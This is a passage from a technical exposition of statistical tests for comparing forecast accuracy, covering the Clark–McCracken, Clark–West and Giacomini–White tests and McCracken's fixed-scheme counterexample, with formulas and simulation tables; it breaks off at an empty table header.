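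The term −β̂²x² is never positive, and its average is about −1/R. The standard error of d̄ is about 2/√(RP), so this term shifts the statistic by roughly −½√(P/R). The shift is −0.5 when P = R and −1 when P = 4R, and with k extra coefficients it is √k times as large. The larger model can't be worse in population, so researchers use a one-sided test that rejects for large positive values, and the negative shift makes it reject too rarely. The problem fades when P/R is close to zero, because the shift disappears and β̂ hardly changes over the forecast period, so the numerator is nearly a sum of independent shocks.

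### Statistics with their own critical values

One answer is to keep such statistics and work out their actual distributions. Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, studied one-step forecasts with this approach. Let e₁ and e₂ be the forecast errors of the small and large model, and let

c = e₁(e₁ − e₂)

In the example above, c is uβ̂x, so it leaves out the negative term. If the large model contains useful extra information, c is positive on average. A small model whose forecast can't be improved by mixing in the large model's forecast is said to encompass it, and the mean of c provides a test of this. Four statistics follow, where MSE₂ is the large model's mean squared error:

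| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| MSE-t (Diebold–Mariano) | √P × d̄ / σ̂_d |
| MSE-F | P × d̄ / MSE₂ |
| ENC-t | √P × c̄ / σ̂_c |
| ENC-F (originally ENC-NEW) | P × c̄ / MSE₂ |

The F versions multiply by P instead of √P and divide by a quantity that doesn't shrink to zero. With one extra predictor and an expanding sample, ENC-t converges to Γ₁/√Γ₂, where

Γ₁ = ∫ [W(s)/s] dW(s) and Γ₂ = ∫ [W(s)/s]² ds, both from s = R/(R + P) to 1

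W is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. W(s)/s plays the part of the coefficient's estimation error after a share s of the sample, and dW(s) plays the part of the next shock, so Γ₁ is the large-sample counterpart of summing uβ̂x. ENC-F converges to Γ₁ alone. Clark and McCracken simulated these distributions to obtain critical values. The table gives those for a one-sided 5% test, for which the normal value is 1.645:

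| Statistic | Extra predictors | P/R = 0.1 | P/R = 0.4 | P/R = 1 | P/R = 2 | P/R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENC-t | 1 | 1.422 | 1.338 | 1.331 | 1.322 | 1.336 |
| ENC-t | 4 | 1.594 | 1.552 | 1.463 | 1.481 | 1.445 |
| ENC-F | 1 | 0.520 | 1.079 | 1.584 | 2.085 | 2.685 |
| ENC-F | 4 | 1.060 | 2.181 | 3.007 | 3.894 | 4.957 |

They then simulated a series that depends on its own last value. When the null is false, it also depends on the last value of another variable, with a coefficient of 0.2. The next table is for R = 100, an expanding sample and a nominal level of 10%. Each size entry lists the rejection rate with the new critical values, then with normal ones. Power is size-corrected.

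| Test | Size, P = 20 | Size, P = 100 | Power, P = 20 | Power, P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-t | 13.2% / 6.0% | 10.7% / 2.0% | 29.4% | 68.8% |
| MSE-F | 10.7% / – | 10.6% / – | 48.3% | 77.7% |
| ENC-t | 13.5% / 9.0% | 11.0% / 6.5% | 38.9% | 85.0% |
| ENC-F | 11.0% / – | 10.5% / – | 59.9% | 90.8% |
| Full-sample F test | 10.2% / – | 10.4% / – | 78.0% | 93.5% |

With normal critical values, the Diebold–Mariano statistic rejects a true null only 2% of the time with P = 100 forecasts and 1% of the time with P = 200. ENC-F is the most powerful of the four out-of-sample statistics. An ordinary F test is more powerful still, because it uses all R + P observations.

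These sizes apply when the researcher knows how many lags the models need. When an automatic rule chose the lags and often picked too few, the size of ENC-F rose to 34.4% with 40 forecasts and 47.0% with 100, because the extra variable acted as a proxy for the missing lag.

The choice of statistic can also change the conclusion. Clark and McCracken added unemployment to a model that forecast US inflation from past inflation, and made 46 quarterly forecasts. The mean squared error fell only from 0.420 to 0.412. ENC-F rejected the null at the 10% level, but MSE-t did not. ENC-F was 5.186 against a critical value of 1.019, and MSE-t was 0.099 against a critical value of 0.614.

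The tabulated critical values apply to one-step forecasts whose errors have constant variance. In other cases the distributions generally depend on unknown features of the data, so Clark and McCracken later proposed a bootstrap. It multiplies the large model's residuals by random normal draws, adds them to the small model's fitted values, and recomputes the statistic on many such artificial series. For longer horizons, the artificial errors also reproduce the overlap between forecasts. In the 2010 chapter's simulations, which used rolling windows and a 10% level, MSE-t had a size between 9.4% and 12.6% with bootstrap critical values and a median size of 2% with normal critical values.

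### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, looked for a test that needs no special tables. Let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the two forecasts. They add back the average cost of the noise in the larger model:

f = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

The researcher computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic from f instead of d and compares it with 1.282 for a one-sided 10% test or 1.645 for a 5% test. In the earlier example, (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)² is β̂²x², so the adjustment removes the term that shifted the Diebold–Mariano statistic to the left. Because f = 2c, the Clark–West statistic is the same as ENC-t.

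The statistic therefore isn't exactly normal either. Clark and West support normal critical values with numerical results and stress that they have no proof. They examined 400 combinations of P/R and the number of extra predictors, each up to 20, for one-step forecasts with constant error variance. Under the expanding scheme, 1.282 always lay between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the true distribution, so a nominal 10% test has a size between 5% and 10%. The rolling scheme had four exceptions, where the 90th percentile was 1.29. Similarly, a nominal 5% test has a size between about 1% and 5%.

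Across 48 simulated settings with one-step forecasts, the adjusted test at the nominal 10% level had a median size of 8.0%, compared with 0.8% for the unadjusted test and 9.6% for a bootstrap. In a design modelled on monthly stock returns, with 120 initial observations and 360 forecasts from an expanding sample, the adjusted test detected a real effect 19.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the unadjusted test and 27.0% for the bootstrap.

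The approximation is worse at long horizons. For twelve-month forecasts from a rolling window with R = P = 120, the nominal 10% test had a size of 18.8%. Its size fell to 11.8% with 720 forecasts, while the bootstrap's size stayed between 10.6% and 11.3%. The bootstrap is the better choice for short records of multi-step forecasts.

### Rejecting in favour of the less accurate forecasts

The Clark–West test can favour a model whose forecasts were worse. In one application, the smaller model predicted US output growth from its own last value, and the larger one added four lags of an index of economic activity. Over 80 quarterly forecasts from a rolling window, the smaller model had a mean squared error of 3.89 and the larger one 3.93. The adjustment was just over 1 and the adjusted statistic was 2.07, so the test rejected in favour of the larger model at the 5% level.

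These results are compatible. The rejection supports the population-level claim that the index helps to predict growth, but it is not evidence that the larger model, with its coefficients estimated on 67 quarters, gives better forecasts.

In their 2010 chapter, Clark and McCracken measured how often a population-level test rejects when two nested models' forecasts are equally accurate in finite samples. They set the coefficient on the extra predictor to give the models equal accuracy, then tested at the 10% level with the bootstrap that assumes a zero coefficient. With R = 150, the test rejected 14.1% of the time with 15 forecasts and 47.3% with 450.

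Their 2009 bootstrap for the finite-sample null changes one step. The researcher estimates the larger model under the constraint that the extra predictors explain just enough variance for the two models to forecast equally well, and generates the artificial data from the constrained model. The method works for both rolling and expanding samples. With one extra predictor, its size was between 9.0% and 11.7%. With three, it reached 16.6% in the worst case, where R was 50 and P was 150. When the larger model did forecast better, the finite-sample bootstrap detected this in 40% of samples in the median setting, compared with 72% for the population-level bootstrap, because it requires a larger advantage. Giacomini and White instead address the finite-sample question by keeping the estimation window at a fixed length.

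### Keeping the variance away from zero

Other recent tests return to the population-level null and change the statistic so that its variance can't collapse. Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, averages the two models' squared errors over different stretches of the forecast period. If the first average covers a share λ₁ of the P forecasts and the second a share λ₂, the statistic is

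Z = √P × (average of e₁² over the first λ₁P forecasts − average of e₂² over the first λ₂P forecasts) / σ̂

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of the squared errors. (These λ's are unrelated to West's weights.) Under the null, Z is approximately normal with mean zero and variance |λ₂ − λ₁|/(λ₁λ₂). With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 1, the variance is 0.11, so Z has a standard deviation of 0.33. Most of this randomness comes from the last tenth of the record, which enters only one of the averages.

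Pitarakis recommends shares close to 1 and reports good size and strong power in simulations with an expanding sample. The method allows for changing volatility and highly persistent predictors, but it requires a stable average error variance. If the series becomes harder to predict in the last tenth of the record, the larger model's average rises and the smaller one's doesn't, even if their forecasts are identical.

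Researchers often don't know whether the variance goes to zero. Suppose one inflation model uses past inflation and unemployment, and the other uses past inflation and oil prices. Neither model is a special case of the other, but if unemployment and oil prices have no predictive value, both reduce to the same model and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is no longer normal. Econometricians call such models overlapping. Clark and McCracken's *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Overlapping Models* proposes either running a preliminary test or using a single conservative test.

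Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid the preliminary test by adding artificial noise. The researcher draws P independent standard normal numbers z_t and computes

(√P × d̄ + η × √P × z̄) / √(σ̂² + η² × average of z_t²)

where η is a small positive number that shrinks as the sample grows. If σ̂ is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the denominator is about 0.51 and the noise hardly matters. If the models coincide and σ̂ is close to zero, the noise dominates both parts of the ratio, which is then approximately standard normal. Corradi and colleagues prove that the size of the test approaches its nominal level uniformly, meaning that it also holds for models that are almost but not quite identical. Their proof covers models estimated and judged with the same loss function, or a P that is small relative to R.

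In their simulations the rejection rate stayed close to the nominal level, while the ordinary test rejected too rarely for overlapping models and too often for non-nested ones. A data-driven rule chooses η by weighing the loss of power against the size distortion. However, two researchers with the same forecasts can reach different decisions because they drew different random numbers, which is most likely when the two models are nearly identical.

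### Machine-learning forecasts

West's theory assumes a fixed number of coefficients and estimates that improve quickly as the sample grows. Neither assumption holds for methods that choose among hundreds of predictors. Anatolyev found that with many predictors, the normal distribution of an average prediction criterion can have a bias as well as extra variance.

Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, give conditions under which the usual test is still valid. Their main example is the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They consider a correctly specified linear model with normal errors and squared loss. Estimation error then raises the average loss by r² on average, where r² is the average squared gap between the estimated forecasts and the forecasts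 with true coefficients. If the errors have variance 1, the standard error of the average loss is about √(2/P).

When r² = 0.05, the bias is 0.05. That is smaller than the standard error of 0.07 with 400 forecasts, but more than three times the standard error of 0.014 with 10,000. Adding forecasts therefore makes the bias larger relative to the standard error unless the estimation sample grows too.

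In an ordinary regression with p coefficients, r² is about p/R, which shrinks faster than the standard error if R and P grow together. For the Lasso, under general conditions, r² shrinks only in proportion to 1/√R and grows with the number of predictors, so the bias can be much larger than the standard error. No method can improve on this rate under the same conditions.

Escanciano and Parra prove that, under the fixed scheme, the usual test is valid if the expected slope of the loss is zero, as in West's theory, and r² shrinks at a faster rate. The Lasso achieves this rate if only a few predictors matter and they aren't too closely related. The slope condition generally fails if the researcher trains a model on squared errors and judges it on absolute or percentage errors. Escanciano and Parra suggest this may explain why simple statistical models beat machine-learning methods on percentage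 errors in a 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues.

They recommend keeping P well below R, whereas many researchers set the two equal. A smaller P shrinks the bias relative to the standard error but leaves fewer forecasts to test. The condition that few predictors matter may not hold either. For exchange rates, their own application, they think many small effects are more plausible than a few large ones.

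## The Giacomini–White tests

Giacomini and White include estimation error in the null hypothesis by changing the large-sample theory. West lets the estimation sample R and the number of forecasts P grow together, so the estimated coefficients converge to their true values. Giacomini and White let only P grow and keep R below a fixed limit, so the coefficients don't converge and their errors remain part of each forecast's expected loss.

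### A window of limited length

The previous section compared a forecast of zero (forecast 1) with the average of the latest R observations (forecast 2). Suppose the true mean is zero and the shocks are normal with variance 1. If u is the next shock and v is the error in the estimated mean, the loss differential is

d = u² − (u − v)² = 2uv − v²

Its variance is 4/R + 2/R², which shrinks to zero if R grows along with P. If R stays at 25, the standard deviation stays at 0.40 however many forecasts the researcher adds. The denominator of the statistic then does not shrink to zero, so nested models need no special treatment.

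Giacomini and White also test a different null hypothesis from West's. Here, West's null of equal population-level loss is true, but Giacomini and White's is false because the average of d is −1/25 = −0.04.

Giacomini and White's theory needs each loss differential to depend only on a limited window of data. If the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart, so does the dependence between loss differentials, and a central limit theorem applies. The estimation method doesn't matter, so the researcher can use Bayesian or nonparametric estimators, give older observations less weight, or vary the length of the window over time. The Lasso's slow convergence, a problem under West's theory, is harmless here because the estimates don't have to converge. The distribution of the data may also change over time, although the theory excludes unit roots.

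Because the window is part of the method, a researcher can compare a model estimated on 60 observations with the same model estimated on 120. The theory excludes the expanding scheme because its estimation sample grows without limit. Giacomini and White considered the fixed scheme compatible with their conditions, but *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (McCracken, 2019) gives a counterexample for the unconditional null. The next section explains this counterexample.

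### The unconditional null

The unconditional null is that the expected loss differential is zero:

E[d_{t+h}] = 0

The statistic is the same as the Diebold–Mariano statistic, but its interpretation differs. When the models are nested, normal critical values are wrong for testing equal population-level loss, but with a rolling window they are approximately right in large samples for testing equal finite-sample loss. The test is two-sided because the smaller model can be better in finite samples.

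The review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) prefers the Giacomini–White test to the Diebold–Mariano test because it accounts for estimation error "through 'conditioning'". But the Giacomini–White test accounts for estimation error because its estimation window is bounded, so the unconditional version does too.

### The conditional null

The second null is stricter. Let F_t be everything the forecaster knows in period t. The conditional null is that

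E[d_{t+h} | F_t] = 0 in every period t

Under the conditional null, nothing the forecaster knows helps to predict which forecast will do better. The average loss differential is then also zero, but the converse is not true. Suppose the expected differential is −0.25 in expansions, which make up 80% of periods, and +1 in recessions. The average is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, so the unconditional null is true, but the conditional null is false because a forecaster who knows that a recession is under way should choose forecast 2.

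A simple case shows how much the conditional null requires. Suppose y_{t+1} = ρy_t + ε_{t+1}, where the shocks are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Forecast 1 is y_t, meaning no change, and forecast 2 is zero. Neither has any estimated coefficients. The errors are (ρ − 1)y_t + ε_{t+1} and ρy_t + ε_{t+1}, so the expected squared losses given y_t are

(1 − ρ)²y_t² + σ² and ρ²y_t² + σ²

The expected loss differential is the no-change forecast's expected loss minus the zero forecast's, or y_t²(1 − 2ρ). It is zero for every value of y_t only if ρ = 1/2. If y_t is 3 and ρ is 0.4, the expected differential is 1.8, which favours the zero forecast. If ρ is 0.6 instead, it is −1.8, which favours no change.

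At ρ = 1/2, the best forecast of y_{t+1} is y_t/2, exactly halfway between the two forecasts. This is a general result for squared loss. If f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts, then

d_{t+1} = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y_{t+1})

Under squared-error loss, the expected loss difference given F_t is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome given F_t is their midpoint. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) argue in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that this can almost never hold with estimated models, an objection discussed in a later section.

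The formula for d_{t+1} is also linear in the outcome, so replacing the outcome with a noisy measurement, as is necessary with stock market volatility, leaves the expected differential unchanged if the measurement is unbiased given F_t. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) uses this property for a wider class of loss functions. The noise still makes the differentials more variable, which lowers power.

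### From instruments to a Wald statistic

A researcher cannot check the conditional null against everything in F_t, so the test uses a few instruments, which are variables known in period t. If the null is true, the product of an instrument z_t and the differential d_{t+h} has an expected value of zero. The researcher chooses q instruments, and the products in each period form a vector g_t with q entries. The first instrument is usually the constant 1, whose product is the differential itself. Giacomini and White add the latest loss differential, d_t.

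For one-step forecasts, let ḡ be the average of the products and Ω̂ the average of g_t g_t′, a q × q matrix of average squares and cross-products. The test statistic is

W = P × ḡ′ Ω̂⁻¹ ḡ

This is a Wald statistic, which measures how far a set of averages is from zero, given their variances and covariances. Under the null, it has approximately a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom in large samples. The 5% critical value is 3.84 for one instrument and 5.99 for two.

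The ten loss differentials from the second section show the arithmetic, although real applications need many more. They give nine pairs of a differential and the next one:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, d_t | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Next differential, d_{t+1} | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 3 |

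The last two rows are the products for the constant and for d_t. They sum to 9 and −1, their squares sum to 33 and 47, and their cross-products sum to 7. With two instruments, the formula becomes

W = [9² × 47 − 2 × 9 × (−1) × 7 + (−1)² × 33] / (33 × 47 − 7²) = 3,966/1,502 = 2.64

This is below 5.99, so the researcher does not reject.

The test squares the differentials rather than their deviations from the average, because their mean is zero under the null. With the constant as the only instrument and all ten differentials, the statistic is 10²/34 = 2.94, and its square root is 1.71. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for the same data is 2.04, which is above the critical value of 1.96. The difference between the two statistics disappears in large samples if the null is true.

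The researcher can compute W by regressing a column of ones on the products, without an intercept, and multiplying the (uncentred) R² by P. A second shortcut regresses d_{t+1} directly on the instruments, but it is valid only if the variance of d_{t+1} given F_t is constant. The variance changes even in the simple case above, where at ρ = 1/2 the differential is −2y_t ε_{t+1} and its variance given y_t is 4σ²y_t². McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, simulated a similar design with d_t as an instrument. With 1,000 one-step forecasts and a nominal level of 5%, the test that ignored the changing variance had a size of 16% to 19%, while the full statistic had a size of 5%.

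### Autocorrelation under the conditional null

Loss differentials are often autocorrelated, but the one-step test doesn't correct for this because its conditional null implies no autocorrelation. Under that null, the expected value of d_{t+1} is zero given everything known in period t, including d_t, so the expected value of d_t × d_{t+1} is also zero. The same argument applies to every earlier differential and to the products of the differentials and the instruments. The long-run variance therefore equals the ordinary variance, and there is no bandwidth to choose.

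At longer horizons, the forecaster makes the next forecast before the outcome of the previous one is known. For two-step forecasts of y_{t+2} in the same example, the best forecast is ρ²y_t, so the null now requires ρ² = 1/2. The differential is −2y_t(ρε_{t+1} + ε_{t+2}), and the previous one is −2y_{t−1}(ρε_t + ε_{t+1}). Both contain ε_{t+1}, and their correlation is 1/3. Differentials two or more periods apart are uncorrelated.

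In general, the null allows autocorrelation only up to lag h − 1, so Giacomini and White include h − 1 autocovariances of the products, with weights that approach 1 as P grows. Diebold and Mariano chose the same cutoff by assuming optimal forecasts, whereas here it follows from the null. Neither argument justifies the cutoff under the unconditional null, where one-step differentials can be autocorrelated at many lags. A researcher who tests only for equal average accuracy therefore still has to estimate a long-run variance.

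### Which instruments to choose

Giacomini and White suggest using measures of past relative performance and business-cycle indicators as instruments. An instrument must be available when the forecaster makes the forecast. Official US recession dates wouldn't qualify, for example, because the committee that sets them announces them months later.

The test can only detect predictability related to the chosen instruments. In the recession example, a constant alone has no power because the average differential is zero. Adding a recession indicator gives a second product with a mean of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the differentials vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of that product's average over 100 periods is about 0.10, so the test can detect the difference.

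Too many instruments also reduce power. Suppose a test with one well-chosen instrument would detect a difference 80% of the time in a large sample. Adding one useless instrument lowers this to 71%, and adding nine lowers it to 43%, because the critical value rises from 3.84 to 5.99 and then to 18.31.

Some instruments also require the data to have more finite moments. The theorem requires the products to have slightly more than two finite moments. If d_t is an instrument and the loss is the squared error, the square of the product contains forecast errors to a total power of eight. This is a strong requirement for the heavy-tailed series discussed earlier.

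### Choosing the next forecast

If past information predicts the loss differential, it can also help to choose a forecast. Giacomini and White propose a rule with two steps:

1. Test the conditional null. If the test does not reject, the data give no reason to prefer either method on the basis of these instruments.
2. If it rejects, regress d_{t+h} on the instruments over the P forecasts. Use the estimated coefficients and today's instruments to predict the next differential, and choose forecast 2 if the prediction is above a threshold, usually zero. Otherwise choose forecast 1.

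For the ten differentials, the regression gives a prediction of 1.32 − 0.41d_t. The latest differential is 3, so the predicted next one is 0.09. If the test had rejected, the rule would have chosen forecast 2 by a small margin.

The researcher can also report how often the rule would have chosen each method over the evaluation period. In the ten-differential example, the prediction is positive for all nine values of d_t, so the rule always picks forecast 2. These proportions use coefficients estimated from the whole period, including outcomes that a forecaster at the time couldn't have known, so they don't measure how well the rule would have worked in real time.

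*Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions* (2024), a study of volatility forecasts, reports these proportions alongside both versions of the test. It interprets a rejection of the conditional null as a sign that past loss differentials help to predict later ones. This doesn't follow if the instruments include a constant, because a difference in average accuracy alone can then cause the rejection. The proportions help to distinguish these two explanations. If the rule always picks the same method, the instruments may affect the size of that method's predicted advantage but not the choice.

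### Giacomini and White's own evidence

In their 2003 draft, Giacomini and White simulated the size of the one-step test with a constant and d_t as instruments. They built two forecasts from actual US inflation data for 1959 to 1998. One was the average of the latest R months, and the other came from a first-order autoregression estimated on the same window. They then generated outcomes as the midpoint of the two forecasts plus random noise, which makes the conditional null true. They tried windows of 36 to 360 months and three noise levels, with 10,000 samples each. At a nominal level of 10%, the test's size was between 8.8% and 9.9% in all 15 settings.

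The power simulations set the expected next loss differential to a fixed fraction of the current one. With windows of 60 to 240 months and a total sample of 368, the test detected this dependence more than half the time once the fraction reached 0.15 to 0.2.

These results show that the chi-square approximation works when the null is true by construction. Because the simulated outcomes never entered the estimation, the results do not establish whether the null can be true for forecasts estimated from the series they predict. The simulations in the published 2006 paper have a similar limitation. McCracken says that Giacomini and White simulated the loss differentials directly, without specifying a series and forecasting methods that would produce them.

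The draft's application used 146 monthly US series to forecast four measures of real activity (industrial production, personal income, sales and employment) and four price indexes, 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. The forecasts covered 1972 to 1998 and came from rolling windows of about 150 months. Giacomini and White compared three ways of handling so many predictors:

- Sequential selection starts with all the predictors and drops those that aren't statistically significant.
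- Diffusion indexes condense the predictors into a few common factors.
- Bayesian shrinkage keeps all the predictors but pulls their coefficients towards zero.

The benchmarks were an autoregression and a random walk. The table counts rejections at the 10% level against the autoregression for the four measures of real activity. Each method has 12 comparisons per loss function.

| Method | Absolute loss, method better | Absolute loss, autoregression better | Squared loss, method better | Squared loss, autoregression better |
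|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian shrinkage | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Diffusion indexes | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Sequential selection | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Estimation error hurt sequential selection, which started with about 130 predictors for some 150 observations and sometimes kept 40 or more. For the price indexes, the three methods mostly did no better than the autoregression.

Conditioning added little to the choice between Bayesian shrinkage and the autoregression, because an unconditional comparison would probably have led to the same choice. In 19 of the 20 rejections in favour of shrinkage, the decision rule would have chosen it at least 92% of the time. For industrial production one month ahead under absolute loss, the p-value was 0.001 and the rule chose shrinkage in every month.

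### Comparing several methods at once

The application compared five methods in pairs across eight variables, three horizons and two loss functions, which took 480 tests. If every null were true, about 48 would reject at the 10% level by chance. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, extended the Wald statistic to test all the methods together. They multiply each instrument by the loss differential between each method and the next in the list. With k + 1 methods and q instruments, the statistic has qk degrees of freedom, and they prove that the order of the list does not affect it. Five methods and two instruments give eight degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 15.51. If the test rejects, a ranking rule sorts the methods into groups within which conditional accuracy is statistically indistinguishable.

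Borup and Thyrsgaard applied this to forecasts of the variance of S&P 500 returns from 2009 to 2013, and here conditioning mattered. Several related models, which predict volatility from its recent averages, performed indistinguishably on average. Some of them gained their advantage over simpler models almost entirely in "leverage" and "jump" states of the market. Another did especially well in normal states but mostly dropped out of the best group in leverage states. Combining forecasts according to the current state was significantly more accurate than the individual methods and competing combinations.

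## How the estimation window breaks the unconditional Giacomini–White test

Giacomini and White's theory treats estimation error as part of the forecasts. Forecasts whose estimation windows overlap share some of that error, which makes their loss differentials autocorrelated. Under the fixed scheme, every forecast uses the same window, so the autocorrelation does not fade as forecasts get further apart. McCracken showed that the test of equal average accuracy then rejects a true null more and more often as the number of forecasts grows.

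### One estimate for every forecast

The counterexample uses the pair of forecasts from the previous sections. The data are a constant mean plus noise, y_t = μ + ε_t, where the shocks ε are independent and normal with variance σ². Forecast 1 is always zero. Forecast 2 is the average of the first R observations, which equals μ + v, where v is the average of the first R shocks. The value of v differs across data sets but is the same for all P forecasts within a data set.

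For one-step forecasts under squared loss, the errors are μ + ε and ε − v, so the loss differential is

d = (μ + ε)² − (ε − v)² = 2ε(μ + v) + μ² − v²

The first term has mean zero because the new shock is unrelated to the estimation sample. The mean of v² is σ²/R. If μ² = σ²/R, the expected differential is zero in every period, and the unconditional null is true.

With σ = 1 and R = 25, this requires μ = 0.2. Suppose the 25 shocks in the estimation sample happen to average 0.1. Forecast 2 is then 0.3 in every period, and

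d = 0.6ε + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.6ε + 0.03

The average differential converges to 0.03 instead of zero, and the differential's standard deviation is 0.6, so the test statistic is about √P × 0.03/0.6 = 0.05√P. That is 1.6 with 1,000 forecasts and 5 with 10,000. If the shocks had averaged −0.3, forecast 2 would be −0.1 throughout, and the statistic would be about −0.25√P, or −7.9 with 1,000 forecasts. This drift is absent only if v² equals μ² exactly, which has probability zero.

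The test correctly identifies the better forecast in both records, since a constant forecast of 0.3 is better than zero when the true mean is 0.2, and −0.1 is worse. A forecaster who plans to keep using the same estimate might want this answer. But the null hypothesis concerns the average over all possible estimation samples, and each record contains only one. In very long records, the test favours forecast 2 in about 68% of data sets and forecast 1 in the other 32%, although the two methods are equally accurate on average.

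### An autocorrelation of 1% that never fades

The term μ² − v² is the same in every period, so it gives the loss differentials the same autocovariance at every lag, 2σ⁴/R². With R = 25 and σ = 1, the autocovariance is 0.0032 and the variance is 0.323, so the autocorrelation is only 1%. But it stays at 1% between forecasts a thousand periods apart, and the variance of the average differential is

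Var(d̄) = 0.32/P + 0.0032

Increasing the number of forecasts, P, reduces the first part of the variance of d̄ but not the second. The two parts are equal when P is 100, four times the length of the window. With 1,000 forecasts, the true standard deviation of d̄ is 0.059, but the usual formula gives only 0.018 because it ignores the second part.

A better estimate of the long-run variance can't fix this, because all the estimators discussed earlier start from deviations from d̄, and subtracting d̄ removes μ² − v². The 1% autocorrelation exists across data sets but can't be detected within a single one. Larger bandwidths, fixed-smoothing critical values and the block-means test all fail for this reason.

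We can calculate how badly the test fails by factoring the loss differential:

d = (μ + v)(2ε + μ − v)

The factor μ + v is constant within a record, so it affects only the sign of the statistic. Apart from this sign, the statistic is approximately a standard normal variable plus √P(μ − v)/(2σ). Since v is normal with standard deviation σ/√R, and μ also equals σ/√R, the sum is normal with mean ½√(P/R) and variance 1 + P/(4R). The size of the test therefore depends only on the ratio of forecasts to estimation observations:

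| P/R | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a two-sided 5% test | 5.6% | 11% | 27% | 70% | 90% |

McCracken's simulations agree with this. With 1,000 one-step forecasts and 5,000 samples per setting, the test had a size of 70% for a window of 25 observations, 51% for 75, 40% for 125 and 34% for 175. The formula gives the same sizes, except for 33% at 175. In short samples, the simulated size is somewhat higher than the formula implies because estimating the variance adds error. With 25 estimation observations and 25 forecasts, the size was 15% for one-step forecasts and 28% for twelve-step forecasts.

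The distortion is small if the estimation window has many more observations than there are forecasts. Adding forecasts increases the distortion, even though it usually makes a test more reliable.

### Which claims the counterexample refutes

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, a two-page note in *Econometrica*, directs the result against two published claims.

Giacomini and White said in their 2006 article that the fixed scheme met the conditions of their theorem. Their theory requires mixing, which means roughly that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. McCracken suspects that they misread a result by White and Domowitz: if the data are mixing, so is any quantity that depends only on the current observation and a limited number of those just before it. Under the fixed scheme, each loss differential depends on only R + 1 observations, but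 R of them are at the start of the sample, and their distance from the forecast grows without limit. In their 2003 draft, Giacomini and White defined each forecast as a function of the most recent observations, which excludes this case.

The counterexample also contradicts Diebold's claim, in the version of his retrospective published in 2015, that the Diebold–Mariano statistic must be asymptotically normal if the loss differential is covariance stationary. The differential in the counterexample is covariance stationary, because it has a constant mean of zero, a constant variance and the same autocovariance at every lag, but the statistic diverges. The second section made the same point with a series that repeats a single random draw forever. McCracken's example shows that something similar can happen in an ordinary forecasting exercise.

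The simulations available at the time could not have revealed the problem. According to McCracken, the null held only on average over the record, not in every period, in Giacomini and White's simulation of the unconditional test. Giacomini and Rossi constructed a suitable series in 2010, but only for the rolling scheme.

Much of the theory still holds. The Diebold–Mariano test is valid for surveys and other forecasts without an estimation window, provided that the dependence between their loss differentials fades over time. West's theory covers the fixed scheme, because it assumes that the estimation sample grows along with P. The one-step test of Giacomini and White's conditional null also works under the fixed scheme, because under that null the expected differential is zero given the estimation sample, so no constant is left over. In McCracken's simulations, this test's size was between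 5% and 7%.

McCracken advises against using the fixed scheme to test equal average finite-sample loss, but few forecasters may need the warning. Shin (2019), discussing McCracken's working paper, looked at 50 regular articles from a year of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Twenty reported statistics of the Diebold–Mariano type, of which eleven used expanding windows, eight used rolling windows and only one used a fixed window.

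### Overlapping windows in the rolling scheme

A rolling window removes the permanent constant because every observation eventually drops out. In the same example, the loss differential becomes

d_{t+1} = 2ε_{t+1}(μ + v_t) + μ² − v_t²

where v_t is now the average shock over the latest R periods. Two windows that start j periods apart share R − j shocks, so the differentials are autocorrelated up to lag R − 1, even for one-step forecasts. With a ten-year window of monthly data, that is 119 lags. The original Diebold–Mariano estimator would include none of them.

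For normal shocks, the autocovariance at lag j is

γ(j) = −(2σ⁴/R²)(1 − j²/R²), for j from 1 to R − 1

The minus sign arises because a shock to the outcome moves d in opposite directions now and later. Suppose the average is positive and the next outcome is unexpectedly high. Forecast 2 was closer to the outcome than zero was, so d rises. The shock then enters the window and tends to push later averages too high, which lowers d for up to R periods.

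With R = 25, the autocorrelation is about −1% at lag 1 and fades to zero by lag 25. These autocorrelations are tiny individually, but together they lower the long-run variance to 0.22, about a third below the ordinary variance of 0.32. A researcher who leaves them out overestimates the standard error, so the test rejects too rarely.

McCracken simulated this design with the Bartlett estimator, Newey and West's rule for the bandwidth and normal critical values. The table shows the size of the 5% test for the shortest and longest windows:

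| Window R | P = 25, h = 1 | P = 175, h = 1 | P = 1,000, h = 1 | P = 25, h = 12 | P = 175, h = 12 | P = 1,000, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
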